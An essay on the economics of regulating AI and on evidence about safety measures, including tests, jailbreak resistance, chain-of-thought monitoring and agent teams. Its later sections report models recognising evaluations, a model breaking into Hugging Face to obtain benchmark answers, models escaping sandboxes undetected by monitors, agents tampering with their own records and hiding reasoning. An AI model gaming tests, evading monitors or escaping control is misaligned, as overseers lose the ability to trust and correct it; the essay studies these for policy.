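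Bourany (2023), in *Price vs Quantity*, sets out the approximation behind Weitzman's result. Near the best expected quantity, marginal cost (the cost of one more unit of clean-up) and marginal benefit (the good it does) are treated as straight lines. The expected advantage of a price over a fixed quantity is then

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

Here σ² measures how uncertain the regulator is about marginal cost. C″ is the slope of marginal cost, which is positive because each extra unit is harder to clean up than the last. B″ is the slope of marginal benefit, which is negative because each extra unit does less good. If Δ is positive, the price does better.

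If marginal cost turns out higher than expected by α, a firm facing a fixed price cleans up less, by α/C″. This saves money but gives up some benefit. The lost benefit is modest when marginal benefit is nearly flat, so the firm's flexibility is worth having, but the loss is serious when marginal benefit is steep. With σ² = 4 and C″ = 1, a marginal benefit slope of −0.5 gives Δ = 1, which favours the price, while a slope of −4 gives Δ = −6, which favours the fixed quantity.

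If errors about benefits and costs are unrelated, uncertainty about the benefits does not appear in the formula, so not knowing how dangerous AI is favours neither a strict limit nor a charge. The choice depends on how sharply the harm rises when protection falls short. For stolen model weights it probably rises very sharply, since one thief can copy them for everyone, which favours a strict limit. For AI-written spam, each extra message does about as much harm as the last, so a charge would do better.

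Weitzman's "quantity", however, is an amount of protection, and firms choose how to supply it. A steep harm curve therefore supports a performance-based rule rather than a mandate for a particular measure. The regulator must also know the two slopes, which nobody has measured for AI. The model's straight lines also poorly describe a catastrophe that happens all at once.

Several governments are regulating the same technology. In *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, Weitzman (2019) found that each jurisdiction should still follow the original rule, comparing its own two slopes, if the uncertainties in different jurisdictions are independent. With frontier AI they mostly are not, because the same few developers sell in California and in Europe, so a safety measure that was unexpectedly expensive in one would be expensive in the other.

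### Adopting a technology that might be dangerous

Shavell, Kaplow and Weitzman took the activity as given. Newer models deal with a technology whose dangers become clear only over time. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, an outcome the paper calls a disaster. If that happens, some sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back.

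In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. Their example starts with a 20 per cent chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. By their equation, the chance that a disaster is still to come falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one and 3 per cent after 40. A sector should switch to the new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss. That loss depends on the chance of disaster, the chance of being unable to switch back, and the size of the damage, so the least dangerous sectors should switch first.

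In that case half the adopting sectors would be stuck after a disaster, with damage of one to five times their output. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, full adoption should take about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6 per cent, and almost 60 when it improves by 3.8 per cent. A technology that improves faster should spread more slowly because its potential for damage grows with its abilities, while most of its benefits lie so far in the future that a short delay sacrifices little of their value.

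Companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. A tax tailored to each sector would correct this. A uniform tax would delay adoption but could not change the order in which sectors adopt, so a profitable and dangerous sector might still go first. Banning the technology in the most dangerous sectors until a set date can help. To set such a ban, a regulator needs to know roughly which uses could do the most harm, but it would need to know more to choose a remedy.

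Acemoglu and Lensman stress that their inputs are very uncertain, so the 40-year figure is an illustration, not a forecast. Two of their simplifications matter more for choosing safety measures. People in the model learn about the danger at the same speed however widely they use the technology, so they can't learn by trial and error. The model also leaves out choices about how people use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman note that faster adoption might be best if rules could prevent misuse.

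### Testing first, then approving or withdrawing

Another economist, Joshua Gans, changed the assumption about learning in a 2024 model, described in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026). In his model, people learn about AI's harms by adopting it, which can justify faster adoption as long as they can reverse it.

In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a developer chooses whether to release an AI system to everyone at once or try it on a limited group first. A larger trial is more likely to reveal the harm the system does to other people. In one version of their formula, if a trial with 10,000 users is certain to reveal the harm, a trial with 2,500 has a 50% chance of revealing it and a trial with 100 has a 10% chance.

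Immediate release makes sense if the benefit to one more user exceeds the expected harm to everyone else. Even tiny harms can add up. If each extra user imposes an expected cost of a hundredth of a cent on each of 10 million households, the total is $1,000 per extra user.

In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, developers are more optimistic than society about the harm AI will do, and nobody else can observe how optimistic they are. This undermines liability, because a developer that expects little harm also expects to pay little in damages. In principle, a tax set in advance could make up for the optimism. But the government would have to know what each developer believed, and every developer would have a reason to feign pessimism because pessimists would pay a lower tax. Gans (2025) found that taxes set in advance could produce the best outcome, but Guerreiro and colleagues reach a different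 answer because developers' beliefs are private in their model.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator cap the size of the trial and, after seeing the results, either approve full release or order the developer to withdraw the system. The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes, and the policy still works when the developer could not pay for the harm. Some developers already hold trials voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. In their formal model, though, unregulated developers make their trials too large because they underestimate the harm and bear little of it.

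Guerreiro and colleagues measure welfare using the regulator's estimate of the danger, so the policy is the best one by that estimate. If the developer's optimism were correct, the policy would hold back a useful product. A critic who doubts that regulators know enough can therefore accept the mathematics but reject the conclusion. Trials also miss some dangers. If one user in a million would try to build a weapon, a trial with 10,000 users will probably not include such a user.

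Trials are useful only if someone can act on the results. When release is irreversible, as it is for model weights that anyone can download, the regulator in this formal model has to approve or forbid the system based on what it already believes.

The recommendation has also changed since an earlier version of the paper. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Teles, Guerreiro and Rebelo, 2023) found that approval or mandatory testing was not enough, but that testing combined with liability was close to ideal when tests were cheap. The 2026 version recommends combining testing with approval instead. That change within three years is a reason not to rely too heavily on either version.

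### A limit that moves

A regulator may not know how quickly companies learn, or whether they can learn about a danger before it is too late. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) looked for the policy with the best worst case across every way a company might learn. In their model, a company decides how far to raise the level of a technology, which could be the amount of computation used to train an AI model, and cannot undo what it has developed.

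The solution is a hard limit, with no additional tax for each step up to it. Below the limit, the company can respond to what it discovers. It is more willing to take risks than the regulator, so if bad news persuades the company to stop, the regulator would have wanted to stop too. The limit guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, where each stretch without a disaster makes the company just confident enough to carry on when a regulator with the same evidence would stop. Without a hard limit, even a small difference in willingness to take risks can lead to unbounded losses in the worst case.

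The regulator should change the limit when its own beliefs change, but not merely because the company says it has become more confident. Suppose a technology at level L brings a benefit of L if it is safe and does harm of L² if it is not. A regulator that is 50 per cent sure the technology is safe, and expects to learn nothing more, should set the limit at 0.5. The limit rises to 2 if the regulator is 80 per cent sure, and to 4.5 if it is 90 per cent sure. Good evidence about safety is therefore very valuable, and so is an agency that can understand it.

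In the November 2025 version of their paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo rank policies by when the regulator uses its information. A rule fixed at the start is feasible but ignores what the regulator learns later. Waiting until the regulator knows whether a technology is dangerous would be ideal, but it isn't feasible, because people may have to develop the technology far enough to do the damage before they discover the danger. The best feasible policy is a limit that the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. Unlike the other policies with the same worst-case guarantee, it gives the regulator no reason to go back on it once the company has acted.

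Planning for an unlikely worst case can mean giving up a lot. Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge that worst-case planning is often a poor guide to policy, but they defend it for risky technologies. The regulator in their model also needs a measure of the technology that tracks its danger. A limit on the wrong quantity would not provide the model's worst-case guarantee.

Koh and Sanguanmoo call their policy an "adaptive sandbox", and the other two groups of economists also call theirs sandboxes. Real regulatory sandboxes, which began with financial products in Britain, usually relax some rules for participating companies and give them guidance. *Regulatory Sandboxes* (Allen, 2025) found little evidence on whether this is good policy. Participating companies seem to benefit, but the studies do not show whether anybody else does. The European Union's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes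 for AI, and The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) calls it an open question whether they can deliver both innovation and safety. A scheme that companies join in return for lighter rules is different from a compulsory limit, so the record of real sandboxes would be weak evidence for or against these models.

### Two measures, one of which works

These models concern how far, how fast or how widely a technology should spread. A committee choosing safety measures has a different problem. For example, suppose there are two measures, A and B, and exactly one works. The committee thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that A works. A company using the wrong measure loses 100 in each period. Both measures cost the same to run.

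If the committee mandates A permanently, the expected loss is 40 per company in every period. If half the companies use A and half use B, the average loss is 50 in the first period and zero afterwards, because every company then adopts the measure that worked. If the committee mandates A but switches to B if A fails, the expected loss is a one-time 40.

Over ten periods, the total is 400 for the permanent mandate, 50 for the split and 40 for the revisable mandate. Most of the improvement comes from being able to change course. Variety adds nothing here, because A's failure proves that B works.

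The committee's speed also matters, because each period it takes to revise the rule adds another 40 to the expected loss. If it needs two periods, the total is 80 and the split does better. Splitting, however, requires companies to learn from each other's failures. A company whose measure has failed may prefer to keep quiet, so splitting may not help much without a rule that companies report failures.

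Variety becomes much more valuable when there are more candidates. Suppose ten measures are equally likely to be the one that works. If companies try all ten at once, the average cost is 90 per company in the first period, and then the search is over. If a committee mandates one after another, it goes through an average of 4.5 failures, which cost 450.

Now return to two measures and suppose that a single failure anywhere is a catastrophe for everyone.

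| Policy | Ordinary failures: expected loss per company | Catastrophic failures: chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate A for ever | 40 every period | 40% |
| Mandate A, revise after failure | 40 once | 40% |
| Split companies between A and B | 50 once | 100% |
| Require both A and B | None, but double the compliance cost | 0%, at double the compliance cost |

Splitting the companies between the two measures, which was a way to learn with little harm, now guarantees disaster because half of them will be using the wrong one. Being able to revise the rules doesn't help, because the revision comes after the catastrophe. Requiring both measures is the only safe policy, and it works without the committee having to guess which is better, as long as one of them works. If there were a 10 per cent chance that neither did, a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe would remain.

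The example leaves out that real measures may work partly, interfere with each other, or stop working when attackers adapt or a new model arrives. Most importantly, failures may stay hidden. If people have only a one-in-five chance of noticing a failure in each period, a wrong mandate lasts five periods on average, and the expected loss under the revisable mandate rises from 40 to 200. Splitting the companies may then help in a way the example doesn't include, because a difference between the two groups may expose a failure that nobody would notice if every company used the same measure.

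If the rules require both measures, nobody learns which one is working as long as nothing goes wrong, so companies keep paying for both. To find out, somebody would have to test each measure separately, in conditions where a failure would harm nobody.

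## What tests show about which AI safety measures work

Researchers have begun to test AI safety measures in settings where a failure would harm nobody. The broadest account of their findings is *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review that Yoshua Bengio chairs. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude that evidence on how well risk management works in the real world is limited, partly because there is too little incident reporting and monitoring. Mature safety-critical industries often require a system to meet a numerical reliability target, but computer scientists cannot yet give that kind of assurance about an AI model.

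A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* warned that the effectiveness of current measures varies over time and between applications.

### Capability tests before release

Capability tests have already changed what companies do. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Outsiders can run such tests too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had studied more than 30 frontier systems in two years when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A regulator could therefore require testing today.

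A model that completes a dangerous task in a test can do that task, but a model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right way to ask. Bengio and colleagues note that the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model as an adversary would, depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds they get and which tools the model can use. A regulator therefore can't conclude that a danger is small because a test didn't find it, especially if the testers had little access or time.

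Standard tests can also miss bad behaviour that appears in use. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warm and empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models, so a regulator looking only at the scores would have had no reason to treat the two groups differently.

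### Why passing a fixed test may not show safety

A car that protects its passengers in a crash at 50 kilometres an hour should also protect them at 40, because physics connects speed to the force of the impact. Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) that no comparable theory connects a model's answer to one question with its answer to another. They imagine a regulator testing a talking toy for children with dangerous requests that all happen to contain the word "help" and safe ones that don't. A model that had only learned to refuse sentences containing "help" would get full marks, then answer a dangerous request that used other words.

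Even a longer test can't cover every possible request, so testers have to take a sample. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10⁶⁰ requests of 20 words. Most are gibberish, but a tester who tried a million every second would get through only about 3 × 10¹³ in a year.

If a tester tries a model on a random sample of customers' requests, the failure rate is a fair guide to how often the model will fail similar customers next month, even if nobody understands why it fails. For ordinary use, then, Stanovsky and colleagues seem to go too far when they conclude that nobody can currently know whether a test of any size indicates how a model will behave in future. Their conclusion holds much better for misuse, because attackers look for requests that work instead of choosing them at random.

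Models can also recognise tests. In 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model may consider this without behaving differently, but the effect on a test could be large. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of cases when it believes the situation is real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test nine times out of ten, testers will measure a failure rate of 0.5 per cent, a tenth of the true figure.

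Developers may also train models to do well on a particular test, as some carmakers tuned engines to pass emissions tests. This need not be dishonest, since a company that fixes every fault a public test reveals will improve faster on that test than in general. Sometimes the model itself finds a shortcut. Mills (2026) reports in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models, to get the answers to a benchmark test.

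A regulator can limit these problems by keeping some questions secret, replacing them often and continuing to test after release. Requiring a competent outsider to test each model would therefore be better than writing a particular test into law. The outsider would still need good ways to measure the safety of advanced AI, and Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Expert Comment*, call the need for better ones urgent.

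### Filters and refusals against misuse

AISI has timed how long its testers need to find a universal jailbreak, a general way of getting round a model's safeguards against misuse. The time rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, an increase of about 40 times, according to the British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But every system AISI tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass.

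These times are for skilled testers, and an amateur might need much longer. But a well-organised criminal group can spare a few hours, and once someone publishes a working method, other attackers can reuse it. A filter's value also depends partly on monitoring, because the delay is most useful if the developer notices the attempts and closes the account before they succeed.

The announcement adds that protection still varies across companies, which may matter more to a regulator than the 40-fold improvement. If one company's safeguards withstand attack for hours and another's for minutes, the weaker company could probably do better. A performance-based rule could require every model to withstand skilled attack for a set time, though the regulator would have to raise the standard as attackers improved. A rule that instead specified the earlier generation's safeguards would have required protection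 that lasted minutes.

Such a rule might also have missed other ways of reducing the same danger. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which developers removed hazardous material from the training data so that the model never learned about biological threats. That should help even without a filter, but a law that required filters would give companies no credit for doing it.

### A measure whose value changed: written reasoning

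Many recent models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. A developer can have a second model check this text for signs of planned misbehavior and block the action before it happens. Hard tasks used to require a lot of written reasoning, so a model planning something harmful would often have had to include the plan in that text.

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several organisations recommended that developers invest in chain-of-thought monitoring alongside other safety methods. They called it promising but imperfect, since some misbehaviour would go unnoticed. They also warned that it might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it.

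For a while the evidence was encouraging. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that frontier models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning. OpenAI found this reassuring because a model that can't control its written reasoning will have difficulty keeping a plan out of that reasoning.

Two months later, AISI published a warning, *Loss of Oversight* by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, which drew partly on 25 interviews with experts and described how this and other forms of oversight might weaken. In December 2026, the institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties it tracked were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The results came from AISI's own tests of models before release, according to its summary,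 *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

One test measured how difficult a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing out its reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model could only solve problems that would take about six. In another test, researchers told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models do this without being told to.

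In another test, researchers told models to try to escape from a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that restricts what a model can reach. A monitor watched the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected simulation, 45 per cent of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm. The figure was below 15 per cent for earlier models and 32 per cent for the newest model AISI tested, whose developer it did not name.

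The 45 per cent figure excludes the 64 per cent of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to take part. Across all runs, it escaped undetected about 16 per cent of the time. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. AISI tested a pre-release version with safeguards switched off. The result measures how well the model can escape when told to, and is a poor guide to how often a released model would try.

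OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, studied two stand-ins for how easily a monitor can follow a model: how much the model can do without written reasoning, and how well it can control the reasoning it writes. Base models with lower perplexity, a measure of how unsure a model is of the next word, could do more without written reasoning. Some changes to model architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, could increase control over written reasoning, and so could training on text that other models had written.

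OpenAI calls both stand-ins imperfect but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), a later compilation of evidence, also found a strong link between perplexity and unwritten reasoning. According to Mills, OpenAI says Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did, but that this was unintentional. If the decline is a side effect of making models better in general, a rule meant to prevent it could have a large downside, because developers might have to give up some of the improvement.

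There may be easier ways to slow the decline in how useful models' reasoning is to monitors. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning helps predict its final output. They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors, and the reasoning of all three improved. The training does not involve a monitor, which matters because rewarding a model for satisfying a monitor can teach it to produce reasoning that looks harmless. These results don't establish whether the method would work on the largest commercial models.

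AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes long reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents have occasionally tried to tamper with their own records, and that their written reasoning still made this plain. In *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, Brodsky (2026) explains that the problem is greatest where the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong.

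If a committee had made this monitoring compulsory in July 2025, it would have had respectable scientific advice behind it. By December 2026 every developer could still have complied, even though the monitors had less to read. An inspector who checked only whether each company ran a monitor would have noticed no change. The rule might still have done some good by giving developers a reason to keep reasoning readable. But to discover the decline, the committee would also have had to make developers measure how much their monitors could catch and report the result. The 2025 paper recommended something close to this, and the European Union's code of practice turns it into a report to regulators, according to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*.

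### Sorting plausible measures by experiment

Developers increasingly use teams of AI agents, each handling part of a job. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) studied why a team can behave less safely than a single agent running the same model, and tested several plausible remedies.

In the main experiment, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95 per cent of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. In the final test, 28 of the 100 patients had sepsis, so meeting the safety goal meant treating at least 27 of them. That would cost at least $1,445 per patient on average, even if the program treated nobody else, so the agents could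 not meet both goals.

The team had one manager and eight programmers. With Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's program. The gap was 36 points with Claude Opus 4.7 and about one point with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it was missing patients, and to fix it when they did. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for those three behaviours, 84 per cent of the single agent's advantage disappeared.

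Some of the remedies worked much better than others:

- Having agents review each other's work did not close the gap, whether the reviewers were specialists, fellow programmers or the manager. Telling them to look for safety problems did not help reliably either.
- A group chat helped some models partially. Its average gain, about 12 points, was not statistically distinguishable from zero.
- A safety specification, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, raised the share of cases caught by about 15 points on average.
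- Naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, added about 26 points, although the results were uneven across models.
- Combining the lead with the specification added about 32 points and was the most reliable remedy.

The lead worked mainly by getting the team to test and repair its program. The specification hardly affected testing or repair but seems to have made each agent more cautious, which may be why the lead and the specification worked well together.

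A committee could easily have required every developer to use mutual review, a familiar safeguard in human organisations. About 30 runs for each combination of model and remedy were enough to cast doubt on it. The experiment also bears on whether a measure that works on one model will work on another. All five models came from Anthropic, but the size of the problem varied by model and task. When the agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Even the combined remedy closed only part of the gap for Claude Opus 4.6.

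The remedies did carry over to a different kind of work. On ten consulting assignments, some of them ethically dubious, a team with an independent ethics lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent when both used Claude Opus 4.1. But another Claude model did the scoring, and the experiments did not include other companies' models. The results support more trials of safety leads, and perhaps a recommendation to use them, but they are weak evidence for requiring them by law.

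### Security, reporting and staged release

Supporters of early rules can reply that some measures, such as guarding files and reporting accidents, are based on long experience in other fields and don't depend on solving these research problems.

Security of model weights is the clearest example. Encryption, limits on who can open a file, and a requirement that two people approve access are ordinary tools of computer security. They work the same way for a model as for bank records, even if nobody understands how the model reasons. Several of the company safety frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compare already promise such controls, but a promise doesn't show that the controls work. A developer could get better evidence by hiring specialists to try to steal its weights. It would have good reason to keep the results from the public, but a regulator could ask to see them in confidence.

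The case is strongest for basic protection against ordinary thieves. It is harder to establish how much security would stop a determined government, and AI models that can break into computers may change the answer. The Hugging Face incident shows that an intruder could be an AI model.

Incident reporting also has a long history in other fields. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes how the International Atomic Energy Agency gives countries a standard vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents, so that they don't have to argue about terms during a crisis. International health rules require governments to report certain outbreaks within a set time. In the United States, designated agencies bring infrastructure companies together to share information.

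Several fields have adopted such schemes, which suggests that they are useful but doesn't show how much harm they prevented. Mengesha also notes that the comparison is limited because AI incidents often lack clear boundaries, as when psychological harm develops gradually among vulnerable users, and because older schemes were refined over decades of practice. Bengio and colleagues consider it too early to assess how new legal requirements for AI companies will affect risk.

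Incident reports can also help people judge other safety measures, which is one reason Casper and colleagues favour requiring them. Mills reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, one researcher concluded that AI agents produce too much activity for people to monitor realistically without the help of more AI. A regulator could use that conclusion when considering whether to require humans to oversee every agent.

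Staged release has less direct evidence behind it. Bengio and colleagues explain that it leaves more options if something goes wrong, which is a good argument but not a measured effect. Some research supports the underlying assumption that real use exposes faults that tests miss. In a medical study they cite, models that had done well on benchmarks still gave unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Comparing similar models released in stages and all at once would show whether developers catch such faults early enough to prevent harm. Until then, a regulator could reasonably require a limited first release for the most dangerous models, but it would have to guess how many people to include and how long the trial should last.

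The ratings below are judgments about the public evidence up to December 2026.

| Measure | Strength of evidence | How quickly the evidence dates | What a regulator could require now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic security of weights | Strong against ordinary theft, from long practice; little public evidence against the ablest attackers | Slowly for basic controls | Named basic controls and confidential break-in tests |
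| Incident reporting | Moderate, from other industries; too early to judge for AI | Slowly, though definitions need updating | Reports of serious incidents |
| Capability tests | Strong when they find a danger, weak when they find none | Quickly | Testing by competent outsiders, with changing questions |
| Filters and refusals | Moderate; they delay skilled attackers but do not stop them | Quickly | A minimum resistance to attack, revised regularly |
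| Monitoring of written reasoning | Moderate, and weakening | Very quickly | Regular measurement of what monitors catch |
| Safety lead and specification for agent teams | Moderate in experiments on one company's models | Unknown; effects vary by model | Further trials |
| Staged release | Weak on harm prevented; good reasons to expect some benefit | Slowly | A limited first release for the most dangerous models |
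| Mutual review and group chat for agent teams | Tests found no reliable benefit | Unknown | Nothing yet |

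## How far experts agree on measures and foresee risks

Tests of AI safety measures leave gaps that a committee would have to fill with expert judgment. Researchers have studied that judgment by asking experts which measures they favour and by comparing experts' predictions with what happened.

### Broad agreement on a list

In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked 92 experts what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence should do. Fifty-one replied, about half of them from such companies and most of the rest from universities and non-profit groups. On average, 85 per cent agreed with each of the 50 proposed practices. Ninety-eight per cent agreed that companies should assess risks before releasing a model, test it for dangerous capabilities and let outsiders audit it.

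No practice faced majority opposition. Sixteen per cent opposed a ban on releasing a model much more capable than any existing one, the most for any practice. Almost as many opposed having AI companies scrutinise each other. A quarter answered "I don't know" about enterprise risk management, probably because they had not heard of the frameworks given as examples.

The experts probably agreed less than their answers suggest. Schuett and colleagues suspect that their abstract wording raised agreement, and they admit that they tended to invite people they already knew. The median respondent finished in 11 minutes, which allows about 15 seconds per practice. Respondents also suggested 50 practices missing from the list, but only two of those came from more than one person.

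In 2024 a second group of researchers asked about effectiveness. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, approached 303 experts, of whom 76 completed the survey. They rated 27 measures against four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democracy, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. These eight measures came out best overall:

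| Measure | Experts who agreed it would work, from the lowest-scoring risk to the highest |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% |
| Outside assessment of the company's own testing | 63–83% |
| Outside audit of the model before release | 62–87% |
| Risk committees, internal auditors and similar structures | 59–79% |
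| Limits set by a third party that trigger a halt | 51–78% |
| Input and output filters | 51–84% |

The top five measures are all ways of finding out about dangers. Filters and mandatory halts, which act on a danger directly, had the weakest support in the category where each did worst. Experts seem to agree more on how to identify dangers than on how to address them, which fits Casper and colleagues' advice to adopt reporting and assessment duties first.

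Respondents gave advanced information security mixed ratings, though basic security has some of the strongest evidence behind it. One likely reason is that they had to rate each measure against all four risks, and protecting a model's weights does not reduce bias.

Uuk and colleagues told respondents to assume that every measure was legally required, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator. This was a sensible way to compare the measures, but it set aside most of the difficulties a real committee would face. Several respondents complained that everything depended on those assumptions. The survey also left out cost, so a respondent could agree that a measure would work and still oppose it.

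Only six of the 76 respondents worked in industry, where people are most likely to know what running a measure involves. Ninety-eight per cent of respondents called outside audits technically feasible, but some respondents commented that auditors have no standard evaluation methods. Uuk and colleagues themselves say the field badly needs measured results, such as changes in the rate of incidents.

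### Agreement on which risks matter

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent study, covered risks instead of measures. It surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and then revise. Of 24 risks, the experts gave 18 more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in the next five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. With "pragmatic mitigations" in place, the number fell to five, which included dangerous capabilities and AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks.

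A committee could use this ranking to decide which hazards to look at first. Treating the percentages as measured probabilities would be unwise, and Saeri and colleagues warn against it. The percentages are averages, which a few very high answers can pull upwards. The definition of catastrophe is also broad. It includes more than a million deaths, but also losses above $100 billion, which a single bad hurricane can cause. The experts judged the mitigations as a package, so nobody can tell from their answers which measure they expected to reduce the risk.

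A committee can sometimes learn more from experts' disagreement than from their agreement. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) describes a Delphi study that used its first round to find the questions on which 29 European experts disagreed most, including how to write regulation that lasts. This study also had few participants from industry.

### Two predictions about biological weapons

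Forecasts are easier to check than opinions about what companies should do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, whether by accident or on purpose. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a particular written test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

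Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Their forecasts were wrong by more than five years, even though most of the experts had worked in the field. A committee that relied on those forecasts would have scheduled its safeguards years too late.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked how much safeguards could reduce the risk. In a scenario where AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25 per cent. The estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if frontier developers had to keep their model weights private and protect their models against jailbreaks, and if companies that make DNA to order had to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, these measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that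 AI had added.

One of those safeguards would apply to DNA companies, so a committee with power only over AI developers could not require it. The estimate also assumes that protection against jailbreaks works, but AISI's testers got past the safeguards of every system they tried. The estimate is evidence that experts consider the danger manageable, though it does not measure how much any safeguard reduces that danger. It also gives a committee a reason to look beyond AI companies for remedies.

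A second study found experts making the opposite mistake. Active Site, a non-profit organisation, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use the internet, and half could also use AI models, some with their safeguards removed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compare the results with the predictions of 77 forecasters:

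| Share of novices completing all three main tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist's prediction | 40% | 30% |
| Median superforecaster's prediction | 16% | 8% |
| Median prediction, all forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists, who knew the most about laboratory work, did worst, although there were only 17 of them. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. In the trial, only about four people succeeded with AI and five without it, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. The trial also used models from mid-2025, which are now well out of date.

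### Which test to require

The 98 per cent agreement on testing for dangerous capabilities in the 2023 survey gives a committee little help in choosing a test, because experts who wanted different tests would have given the same answer. The two biology studies address the same danger, but their 2025 results differed. AI matched leading virologists on the written test, while novices with AI did no better in the laboratory than novices without it. A committee that required the written test might have restricted models that gave beginners little practical help, and one that required the laboratory trial might have cleared models that could help a trained biologist.

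Experts also seem unsure how much weight the written test deserves. The median expert in the first study expected the annual risk to be five times as high once AI passed it. The forecasters in the second study answered after o3 had passed, yet their median was 0.3 per cent, the same as the first group's starting figure. They were different people answering a slightly different question, so the results do not directly contradict each other, but they are a reason to be careful with estimates that assume a hypothetical AI ability, including the estimate for safeguards.

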